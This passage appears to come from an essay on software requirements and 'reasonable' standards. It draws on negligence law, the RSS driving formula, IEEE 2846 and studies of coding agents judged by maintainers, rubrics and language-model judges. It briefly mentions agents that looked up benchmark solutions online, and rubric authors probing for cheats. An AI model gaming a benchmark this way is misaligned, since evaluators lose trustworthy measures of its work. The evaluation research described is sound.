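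For the online shop, the objection largely succeeds. If the shop takes a million orders a year and one in 10,000 does not fit the definition, a hundred will go wrong. A clerk can correct those by hand, and it would be absurd to reject a definition that handles the other 999,900. Waismann's standard for a good concept also seems right here, since the definition serves the purpose the shop devised it for.

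The objection is weaker when a single error would be a disaster, or when nobody can step in. The warning system at Thule could have started a war even if it had been right about every object in the sky except the moon. People prevented one by looking at the system's output before acting on it. Smith therefore suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down, to give people more time to do this.

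The division into core and penumbra tends to hide the fact that Fuller's cases are harder to catch than those in the penumbra. A case in the penumbra usually looks odd, so a programmer may notice a shipped order with a total of zero and could easily have the export set such orders aside for a person to check. Fuller's cases lie in the core, where the rule seems to apply without doubt. The order for the broken lamp has the same status as thousands of orders that the export correctly leaves out, so nobody has a reason to look at it until the customer complains.

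## Reasonableness as a standard

A requester who can't list the unusual cases in advance can still ask a programmer to "handle errors reasonably". Lawmakers similarly set numerical speed limits but also require people to drive with reasonable care, which no statute defines in full. Lawyers call this kind of norm a *standard*, and people work out most of what it requires only when they decide particular cases.

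### The reasonable person

In cases of negligence (careless harm), a court asks whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person would have in the same circumstances. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack near his neighbor's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. The court rejected this defense because a standard based on each person's judgment would vary as much as the length of people's feet.

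What is reasonable therefore depends on what an imagined person suited to the task would do. For an operation, that person is a competent surgeon. It also depends on the circumstances, so a speed that is reasonable on a dry road may be careless on ice. Lawmakers often leave "reasonable" vague on purpose because, as Hart argued, they have not yet weighed every case.

What is reasonable can differ from what is typical. In March 1928, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) an American appeals court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a useful device. Typical driving can also fall short of traffic rules. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) used a three-second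 gap to represent the German requirement to leave enough room to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly. Drivers in American traffic recordings violated that rule by about 10% on average.

Reasonable care is also less than the best possible care. The order note that starts with an equals sign, which a spreadsheet may run as a formula, shows all three levels:

- A *typical* export writes the note exactly as the shopper typed it, because common CSV libraries do that and many programmers never think about spreadsheets.
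- A *reasonable* export puts an apostrophe in front of the equals sign, or its programmer asks the shop owner what to do. Either takes an hour or two.
- An *optimal* export uses whichever defense best balances safety, accuracy and cost across every spreadsheet program on the market. Finding it might take a month, and hardly any shop would pay for that.

*TestJack* excuses an omission if more than half of the models make it. This majority rule measures what is typical, which is some evidence of what is reasonable, but the tug owners could have used the same rule to excuse their own omission.

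### Learned Hand's formula

Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tug opinion, later tried to state the standard in algebra. *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) concerned a barge, the *Anna C*, that broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull, and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for the sinking.

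Hand reviewed a century of similar cases and found no general rule about when an attendant may leave a barge. The owner's duty, in Hand's view, depends on the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who skips the precaution is liable if:

> B < P × L

Suppose the defense against formulas in the CSV export costs $200 of a programmer's time. Without it, there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that somebody steals the shop's customer data, causing a $300,000 loss. P × L is then $600, more than the $200 cost, so leaving out the defense is careless. Now suppose the defense is in place and has cut the chance of theft to 1 in 10,000 a year. Even a perfect security audit, priced at $20,000, would prevent an expected loss of only $30 a year, so under the formula, the owner does not have to buy it.

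The formula is hard to apply because people rarely know the numbers. If the chance of theft were 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 500, P × L would be $150 and the programmer could reasonably skip the defense. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely for one small shop. Hand conceded in a later case, *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), that such quantities can hardly ever be estimated numerically. He used no figures for the *Anna C* either, relying instead on the short January days, the wartime traffic and the likelihood of hasty work in a crowded harbor. He concluded that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours in daylight, but left open whether this was also required at night. He also wrote that the barge must not become the attendant's prison, a burden with no obvious price.

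Another objection is that the formula adds up costs that fall on different people. The shop saves the $200, while its customers bear much of the $300,000. Some people think a shop owes its customers more protection than a comparison of totals suggests. In 1972, by contrast, the legal scholar Richard Posner took the formula as evidence that negligence law aims to minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions. If Posner is right, reasonable care and optimal care are the same, and the third export above differs from the second only in how it counts the cost of searching.

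For software, the formula's most serious limit may be that somebody has to name a precaution before anyone can weigh it. The formula therefore helps people argue about known dangers but not find unknown ones. In court, the injured party names the precaution after the accident. A programmer who has never heard of spreadsheet formulas cannot estimate *P* for the harm they could cause.

### A formula for following distance

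Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) made a more ambitious attempt in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, where they tried to express the legal duty of reasonable care mathematically. The three, who work at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted an interpretation of the duty that matches how people understand it, does not make the car so cautious that it blocks traffic, and allows a proof that the car complies.

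RSS guarantees only that the car will not *cause* an accident, not that it will never be in one. A car boxed in on a busy highway can't stop the cars around it from steering into it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying parked.

Even the simplest rule needed care. Common sense holds that a driver who hits another car from behind is at fault, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out an exception, in which the car in front rolls backward down a hill into the one behind. They therefore begin with cars that only drive forward. In the worst case they consider, the car in front brakes hard, the car behind takes a moment to react, and both brake to a stop. The rear car must keep at least this distance:

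> d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The terms are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ (rho), the reaction time of the rear car
- a, the most that the rear car might accelerate before it reacts
- b_r, the braking rate that the rear car will at least reach
- b_f, the hardest that the front car will brake

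The first three parts add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last part is the distance the front car covers.

Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, use a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, an acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking rates of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. If both cars travel at 100 km/h, or 27.8 meters per second, the distance in meters is:

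> 16.7 + 0.9 + 78.9 − 48.2 = 48.3

The result is close to a German rule of thumb, 50 meters at 100 km/h, because Reimann and colleagues chose their braking rate to match it. Other assumptions give very different distances at the same speed:

| Changed assumption | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 48 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 58 m |
| The rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 88 m |
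| The front car may stop instantly | 97 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to react | 103 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which keeps this distance, and brakes as the model requires whenever the gap becomes too small, never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this part of the model with a theorem prover. But the proof holds only if the front car doesn't brake harder than b_f, and a driver behind can't know what brakes that car has. Setting b_f high enough to cover nearly every car requires a longer following distance, while a lower value keeps traffic moving but will sometimes underestimate how hard the front car brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore propose that regulators set the parameters to "some reasonable values", so their formalization of reasonableness still depends on someone's judgment of what is reasonable.

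The formula still helps engineers who disagree about careful driving. Before RSS, they had little to refer to. Now they can argue about whether b_f should be 8 or 10 and calculate what difference it makes on the road. But the formula leaves out anything that isn't one of its variables. A careful driver leaves extra room behind a learner or somebody who is looking at a phone, while the formula gives the same 48 meters unless an engineer has thought of such drivers and adjusted the numbers.

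### "Reasonably foreseeable" in IEEE 2846

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022 by the professional engineering association IEEE, concerns what a self-driving car should assume about other people on the road. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines behavior as *reasonably foreseeable* if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

For each of a set of common situations, the standard lists the quantities that a designer has to bound. When one car follows another, for example, the designer must assume a maximum braking rate for the car in front, called β_max. The overview gives no value for β_max but mentions two regulatory precedents. A German rule lets designers assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule for automatic lane keeping treats braking by the automated car at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency maneuver.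 For pedestrians, the overview lists published speeds that range from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a runner, about as fast as the best sprinter in the world. A pedestrian could technically run that fast, but a car designed to allow for such a runner behind every parked van would have to drive extremely slowly.

IEEE (2024) followed with a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to find suitable values for a given setting. IEEE's working group says that complying with either document doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe, and the 2022 standard doesn't cover errors in what the car perceives.

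Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to derive the values from real traffic, using almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. They took the highest value they observed as the bound. In 328 cases of one car following another motor vehicle, the vehicle in front never braked harder than 2.01 m/s², a fifth of the rate in the German rule.

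That figure would be dangerous to assume. With Reimann and colleagues' other values and both cars at 50 km/h, the RSS distance is 21 meters if the front car may brake at 8 m/s², and zero if it brakes at no more than 2.01 m/s². Three hours on a campus probably included no emergency stop, and a longer recording would have raised the maximum. However long the recording, somebody must still decide how rare an event has to be before a car may ignore it. Li (2026) argues more generally in *Metis AI* that what "reasonable care" means in a particular case is a question about values, which people have to settle by deliberation, not with more data.

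Li's further claim that formalizing this kind of judgment destroys it seems too strong. German regulators deliberated once and settled on 10 m/s², and a machine can apply that number millions of times. The number will be wrong for some cars, but many drivers' guesses will be wrong too.

The zero also reveals a fault in the formula. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that the formula compares only where the two cars come to rest. A rear car with much better brakes can hit the front car while braking, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. In the example at 50 km/h, the rear car needs a gap of about 3.5 meters. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less sharply than the front one, which a designer filling in measured values could easily overlook.

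Koopman and colleagues, one of whom worked for Intel, Mobileye's owner, also doubt that a single set of numbers can work. Braking depends on ice, slopes, bends, worn tires and brake upgrades that the follower can't see. If a designer assumes the worst of all of these everywhere, nobody will want the car. They suggest dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as an icy hill or a flat dry road, with separate limits and a separate proof for each. The uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly recognized its region. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports another complaint that RSS makes overly simple assumptions about how other road users behave in mixed traffic.

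Defenders reply that every driver makes such assumptions. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that people expect the car in front to brake like an ordinary car and not a race car. Without some such assumption, a self-driving car would keep enormous gaps, slow traffic and annoy the drivers behind it. This is a good argument for making an assumption, but it doesn't help in choosing between 8 and 10. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, since it depends on what a particular society accepts. The right values may therefore differ between Berlin and Naples even if the cars and roads are identical.

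It is sensible to check how much the verdict depends on the choice of assumptions. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does this for simulated collisions by replacing the car under test with three reference drivers in turn, each built on different assumptions, and comparing the verdicts on who was responsible. When all three verdicts agree, the dispute over the right assumptions matters less for that collision.

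### Law written as code

RSS formalizes one duty, but others have tried to turn whole statutes into programs. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published a translation of a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. Much of the act suits this treatment. For example, a person born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a citizen or settled there. Given a family's details, a program can chain such rules together and explain its answer.

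The act also contains terms such as "good character" but gives no rule for applying them. The program could ask its user whether an applicant has good character, or answer that the applicant qualifies if their character is good. Either way, a person makes that decision. In 1988 Trevor Bench-Capon and Sergot proposed that, for terms with open texture, the program could contain rules that support applying a term and rules that oppose it, and present the arguments on both sides for a lawyer to weigh.

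Later systems use much stronger logic. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for checking an AI system's proposed actions against legal or ethical rules. LogiKEy has three layers: a logic of obligation and permission, a theory of the relevant law written in that logic, and the applications that use the theory. Its builders can change any layer and use a theorem prover to check the consequences.

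One of Benzmüller and colleagues' case studies concerns the European Union's data protection regulation, which requires organizations to take "every reasonable step" to correct inaccurate personal data. Given a suitable theory, a theorem prover could derive that an organization that took no reasonable step has broken the rule. But a lawyer or programmer has to specify in the theory whether a monthly check of customers' addresses is a reasonable step.

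In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) argues that words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" should resist formalization, because they are meant to leave room for context and changing norms. Tax law, by contrast, mostly applies arithmetic to dates and amounts, so tax software works well. Even there, cheating tends to happen before the arithmetic, when somebody assigns real events to accounting categories.

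Wiles also wrote a contract for an imaginary robot guard dog as executable rules. The dog must stop anyone who comes within 100 meters of the house at night, must stay within 200 meters of it, and "may use its taser". The first two rules compare distances and are easy to program. The taser rule takes a value called `condition` and grants permission when that value is true, but the contract doesn't mention any condition and the program never defines one. A court would spend most of its time on when the dog may use the taser, because the law generally allows only reasonable force against an intruder. Wiles acknowledges a similar gap in the order to "stop a person", which might mean to warn, block or tackle them.

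Precise language does not guarantee a correct translation either. Wiles asked a January 2024 version of GPT-4 to translate four short legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule. One statement required satellites to stay more than 200 kilometers from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would have calculated a distance of zero for a satellite 400 kilometers directly above the station. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, and a few good test cases would expose this one, but testing cannot determine the right value of `condition` because nobody has decided what it should be.

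### "Handle errors reasonably"

In a request for a CSV export, the phrase "handle errors reasonably" puts in writing what an ordinary request only implies. A good programmer would do the same work without being asked. But if the export hides its errors and delivers an empty file, the shop owner can point to the phrase and call this a defect, even though no more specific rule prohibits it.

As with the farmer's haystack, a programmer or agent cannot defend its work by saying it did what seemed best. The phrase means what a competent programmer would do for this shop and these customers, so the circumstances matter, and an agent often doesn't know them. An owner could add: "Accountants use this file for tax returns, and they cannot correct the database." An agent can infer that a missing order is worse than an error message, and that the message should tell the accountant whom to contact. The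 added sentence is probably more useful than the word "reasonably", and it also helps with errors that neither the owner nor the agent has thought of.

A machine can't check the phrase directly, so in SWE-CC's terms it is a judgment rule. A team could instead try to test it by agreement among competent people. English law once used a similar test for doctors. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, doctors were not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted as proper.

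For the export, the team might take ten awkward cases, such as the order dated February 31, and record what the program does with each. Five experienced programmers who have not discussed the cases would then judge every result. They should say whether a competent programmer *could* have chosen this behavior for this shop, not whether they would have chosen it themselves. One may prefer to leave the date blank with a warning, and another to leave the order out and report its number. Both can accept either solution, just as two surgeons can prefer different operations without accusing each other of negligence. Programmers should therefore agree more on this question than on which of two snippets is more readable, where engineers often differed.

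A unanimous panel of five is fairly strong evidence that most competent programmers would accept a behavior. If only half would, five chosen at random would all accept it about 3% of the time (½ to the fifth power). A single objection is weak evidence against the behavior, because even if 90% would accept it, the panel would be unanimous only 59% of the time. A split of three to two suggests that the case lies in the penumbra, and that the owner should choose the behavior and write it down so that an ordinary test can check it from then on. Like a precedent, each disputed case then adds to the written rules.

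Agreement is evidence of reasonableness but does not define it. In *Bolitho* (1997), Britain's highest court added that the medical opinion must withstand logical analysis, so a court could reject a practice that many doctors followed for no good reason. A panel of tug owners in 1928 might well have agreed that a tug needed no radio. Five programmers who have never heard of spreadsheet formulas will all accept an export that writes order notes unchanged, but only because they all lack the same knowledge. A more varied panel would reduce this risk, since an accountant who opens such files every day, or a security specialist, may object to something that every programmer considered normal.

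## Judgment by human reviewers and language models

Most software projects rely on the judgment of one or two people rather than a panel. A maintainer reads each pull request and merges it or asks for changes. The maintainer can consider every expectation at once, including unwritten ones, but the review takes a skilled person's time. Many teams therefore have a language model review changes as well, and AI developers use models to grade far more code than people could read.

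### Test results and merge decisions

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, compared maintainers' decisions with test results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. In this benchmark, an issue counts as resolved if an agent's patch passes a set of hidden tests. Four maintainers took part: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the issues.

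The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by agents running five models, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. They reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they would in ordinary work, without knowing who or what had written each one, but they could not run the project's usual automated checks because the patches applied to old versions of the code. METR also asked them not to insist on new tests, and this request helped the agents.

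The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. Suppose an agent's patches pass the tests on 60 of 100 issues and maintainers would merge 24 of them. The gap is 36 percentage points. Since 24 / 0.68 is about 35, the adjusted gap is 25 points. The actual average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

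The calculation assumes that a maintainer would reject every patch that failed the tests. The 31 failing patches support this assumption, since the maintainers found a valid patch among them for only one of the 27 issues covered.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Because Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, the figures can't show whether pytest has higher standards or a stricter maintainer.

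### Human judgment is noisy too

Maintainers rejected a third of the merged human patches, possibly because the project's standards had risen since the original merge, because the original reviewers had information from a discussion, or because two competent people can disagree. Most of the rejected patches seem to have fallen only slightly short, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to something they would merge.

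When METR counted every patch rated at least 80% of the way there as a success, the agents' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so the patches that fell short were not all near misses.

A baseline from 47 patches is also imprecise. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. In the example above, the adjusted gap would fall to 16 points with a baseline of 54% and rise to 30 with one of 80%. There is a gap in both cases, but its size is too uncertain to report as precisely as 24.2.

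The comparison with human patches was also unequal, because people had usually revised theirs in response to reviewers before the original merge, while each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks that better prompting and a chance to revise would probably fix many of the agents' remaining problems, and it does not treat the gap as a limit on their ability. It also warns that it used only one benchmark and one agent setup, that maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, and that projects' standards may change as agents write more code. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

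### Rejections that better tests could prevent

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not properly fix the issue, some fixed it but broke other code, and others worked but were poorly written or did not follow the project's standards.

Better tests could catch most functional faults, such as an export that drops the leading zeros from order numbers. A rejection for a fault like this shows only that the tests were incomplete. Rejections for poor quality are better evidence of what judgment adds, although a linter could catch some of those faults too.

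The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often but wrote more patches whose only serious fault was their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models. Quality therefore improved along with other skills, at least in some models, even though it did not count towards the benchmark score.

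Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, and others pass incomplete solutions. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. When a test result and a maintainer's judgment differ, either could be wrong.

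Maintainers also miss functional faults, as they did when they merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues found to be useless. For most of these fixes, the tests submitted with the change also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix worked. Reviewers could have discovered this in a few minutes by running the new tests on the old code, which would have been more reliable than careful reading.

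### What happens after the merge

If the faults that maintainers object to did serious damage, teams that merge much more AI-written code should soon have to undo more of it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, looked for this effect at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers in June 2025 to merge twice as many pull requests. They studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

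By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labeled about 90% of them as written by AI. Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and follow-up fixes did not become more common.

This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it suggests that the gap METR found matters less in practice than it first appears. The company's developers could correct an agent's work before submitting it and respond to reviewers afterwards, while the agents in METR's study had a single attempt. A patch that a maintainer would send back often needs only one short revision before the same maintainer would merge it.

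But reverts are a narrow measure of quality, because somebody has to notice a problem and consider it bad enough to undo the change. Suppose an agent writes a new function to format dates in the CSV export, although the project already has one. The export works and nobody reverts the change. Two years later, a programmer changes the date format in the original function, but the export keeps using the old format. Counting reverts and quick fixes would miss this damage, and He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

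Each reviewer's load also doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, automated AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. A merge at this company in 2026 was therefore weaker evidence of human approval than a merge in 2024, even though the company counted both the same way.

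*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in open-source AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it seems to come from a few people who submit many changes.

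*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of follow-up fixes, is less reassuring than the company's figures. It found that 4.5% of merged pull requests from agents needed a verified fix within 30 days. That is 1.62 times the rate for people's pull requests, which must therefore be just under 3%. The difference is large enough to matter to a project that merges hundreds of agents' changes. Apart from the code itself, the information available at the time of the merge hardly distinguished the changes that later needed fixing, so a person or a model has to read the code.

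Real merge decisions also depend on things outside the patch. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes on principle, but they wanted a limited scope, an explanation based on the project, evidence beyond passing automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge. Two identical patches can therefore deserve different decisions if only one has a responsible owner. METR's reviewers could not take this into account, and neither can a program that reads only the patch.

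### How much of taste a machine can check

Some of what reviewers care about is easy to check by machine. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such checks help explain which models people prefer. The paper first appeared in October 2025 as *Vibe Checker*, named after the informal "vibe check" people use to decide whether generated code feels right.

The researchers started with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a linter for Python. They narrowed these down and added some about explanations outside the code, which gave them 30 instructions that models often failed to follow. One limits the length of a line, another limits the number of branches in a function, and a third requires a particular format for documentation. A short program checks each instruction and returns pass or fail. The researchers added five instructions to each of 2,195 programming problems and tested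 31 models.

When given all five instructions together, the best model followed every one on 46.75% of the practical tasks and 40.95% of the contest problems. These rates are low mostly because small failure rates compound over five instructions. On the practical tasks, Claude Opus 4 followed 85.6% of the individual instructions, and 0.856 to the fifth power is 0.46, almost exactly its rate for following all five. The instructions also lowered the share of programs that passed the functional tests by about 6% on average, although none of them concerned what the program should compute.

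To measure preference, Zhong and colleagues used ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Its coding section had more than 800,000 votes. They gave each model a combined score:

> score = α × (instructions followed) + (1 − α) × (tests passed)

The score depends only on tests when α = 0 and only on instructions when α = 1. For the practical tasks, the score matched the ratings best at α = 0.4 when the comparison used the sizes of the numbers, and at α = 0.7 when it used only the models' rankings. The mixture did clearly better than either part alone. Instructions alone predicted the ranking better than tests alone for practical tasks, but worse for contest problems.

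The researchers chose α to fit the same ratings they were trying to match, and the choices included 0 and 1, so the best mixture could not have done worse than tests or instructions alone. Only the size of the improvement is therefore informative.

The comparison is also between models, not between pieces of code. The people voting on LMArena had not asked for lines of at most 79 characters, and many of them probably wouldn't notice the difference. A model that follows such instructions reliably is likely to follow other instructions too, and voters may have liked that. If so, the 30 checks measure how carefully a model follows instructions. To show that the checks capture taste, the researchers would have to use them to predict which of two correct answers by the same model a person prefers.

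The voters also saw short answers that they would never have to maintain. Zhong and colleagues say that checks of this kind can't assess API design (how other programs interact with the code), maintainability or elegance. So the study shows that people's preferences depend on more than passing tests, and that simple checks can detect part of the difference between models. It doesn't show how much of people's taste those checks cover.

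### Working code that a maintainer rejects

A task from FrontierCode, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition, shows what a linter would miss (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` for a C++ project and use it for every warning in the code. The function adds the word "warning:" to the text and sends it to standard error, the usual channel for error messages.

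For one warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used `LOG_WARNING` for the first line but sent the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text as if the agent had used `LOG_WARNING` throughout, so testing the program's current behavior wouldn't reveal the difference. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The maintainer considered this serious enough to reject the patch.

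Once the maintainer has noticed the problem, checking for it no longer depends on judgment alone. A script could search for direct writes that follow a call to `LOG_WARNING`, or a test could replace the function with one that writes elsewhere and see whether any text still appears in the original place. The hard part was realizing that the function was meant to let a programmer change all warnings in one place.

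### Rubrics and language-model judges

A language-model judge is a model that grades work against a written criterion or a general standard. The simplest kind receives the request and the patch, along with a question such as "Is this good enough to merge?" It has to decide for itself what matters, and may decide differently next time. A *rubric* replaces the general question with a list of narrower ones. For the CSV export, a small rubric might look like this:

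| Criterion | Who or what grades it | Weight | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order appears with the right total | Tests | 4 | Yes |
| The patch leaves unrelated files alone | Script | 2 | Yes |
| Dates use the project's own formatting function | Language model | 2 | No |
| Customers can understand the column headings | Language model | 1 | No |
| Comments explain only what the code doesn't | Language model | 1 | No |

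FrontierCode uses the same kind of scoring. A patch that fails a required criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the criteria it passes. A patch that fails only on date formatting would score 8 out of 10, and one that also edits the checkout page would score zero.

More than 20 maintainers wrote the rubrics for FrontierCode's 150 tasks, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The process had several steps:

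1. The maintainer lists the criteria, sets their weights and decides which are required.
2. Wherever possible, tests or scripts do the grading. A language model grades softer qualities, such as readability, and the patch passes if the model's score reaches a set threshold.
3. The maintainer tries to get a passing score with a lazy or deliberately wrong solution. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks for further ways to cheat.
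4. The maintainer writes a good solution with a different design, to make sure that the rubric accepts it.
5. The maintainer writes four solutions of different quality and confirms that their scores are spread out in the right order.
6. Other engineers and a Cognition researcher review the result.

One of the automated criteria requires the agent's new tests to fail on the original code. This addresses the weakness that Qi and colleagues found in merged performance fixes.

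FrontierCode is also the most direct evidence on models newer than those METR studied. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 then scored about 30% on the hardest subset. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the 100 hardest tasks, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. This score isn't strictly comparable with the 34.3% because it is from a revised version of the benchmark that gives no credit to agents that looked up the solution online, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains.

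Agents are getting better at writing code that maintainers would accept. But these scores are not merge rates, and they come from a company that sells a coding agent. FrontierCode also has no equivalent of METR's 68%, the rate at which good human work met the same standard applied to agents. Without that baseline, it is unclear how close 54.6% is to the level of a competent contributor.

### Agreement with experts

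*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, is the most detailed recent measurement of a judge's performance on code. The researchers divided 43 feature requests from real development work into 750 criteria. For each criterion, they wrote a contract that sets out the behavior the patch must have and any acceptable alternatives.

Their judge first runs a script that rejects patches that plainly break a fixed condition. A search program then collects the code relevant to the criterion, including the places where other parts of the system call it. Claude Opus 4.8 reads this code and decides whether each condition holds, citing its evidence. Finally, fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict of "covered", "partial" or "missing".

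Three technical reviewers examined all 750 verdicts on one set of patches. The table compares the full procedure and several simpler ones with the reviewers' conclusions.

| Judging procedure | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 95.2% |
| Full procedure, but the model reads the whole patch instead of selected code | 87.7% |
| Full procedure, but the model gives a verdict directly | 76.3% |
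| Full procedure, but without the contracts | 70.3% |
| Agent that explores the code itself, with the contracts | 78.0% |
| Plain judge | 77.6% |
| Plain judge with the contracts | 76.0% |

Removing the contracts hurt the full procedure most, but giving them to a plain judge didn't help. A precise criterion apparently helps only if the judge also finds the right code and answers one small question at a time.

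The 95.2% agreement is probably too high. The reviewers saw the full procedure's verdicts and evidence when deciding whether each verdict was justified. People in that position tend to accept a plausible answer they would not have given themselves. This would raise agreement for the full procedure and lower it for the alternatives, whose answers the reviewers were not looking at. A fairer test would have the reviewers grade the patches before seeing the verdicts.

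Nearly all of the criteria concern what the software must do and how it connects to the rest of the system. Liu and colleagues recorded observations about code quality separately and left them out of the score. The judges in SWE-SHIELD matched experts on about 81% of patches when assessing design constraints from code reviews, which are closer to matters of taste. Dang and colleagues, who built SWE-CC, chose not to use a model judge. Experienced engineers hardly agree on questions such as how many comments a function should have, so no judge could agree with all of them.

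Even when a judge's agreement is high, a sizeable share of the patches it accepts can be bad. Suppose 20 patches in 100 deserve to be merged, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both good and bad ones. It accepts 19 of the 20 good patches and 4 of the 80 bad ones, so about one in six of the accepted patches is bad.

### Consistency and bias

Liu and colleagues also had their judge grade the same 43 patches three times. The average score was very stable, at 66.70, 66.47 and 66.40 out of 100. The scores of individual patches typically varied by 2.4 points, compared with 8.8 points when the agent did the whole task again. But three patches counted as complete in the first grading, two in the second and three in the third. A small change in score can change the result for a patch near the passing threshold, so a team that uses a judge to accept or reject single changes should expect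 some decisions to flip.

The judge gave little credit for superficial matches. Patches that contained the expected names but left the functions empty scored 4 out of 100, and unrelated patches scored zero.

In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported other biases in model judges comparing two answers to general questions. The judges tended to favor an answer because of its position, preferred longer answers, and may have favored answers in their own style. A team can control for position by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counting only the verdicts that stay the same. Length bias is harder to control for in code, because the extra lines in a longer patch may be a necessary check or useless comments.

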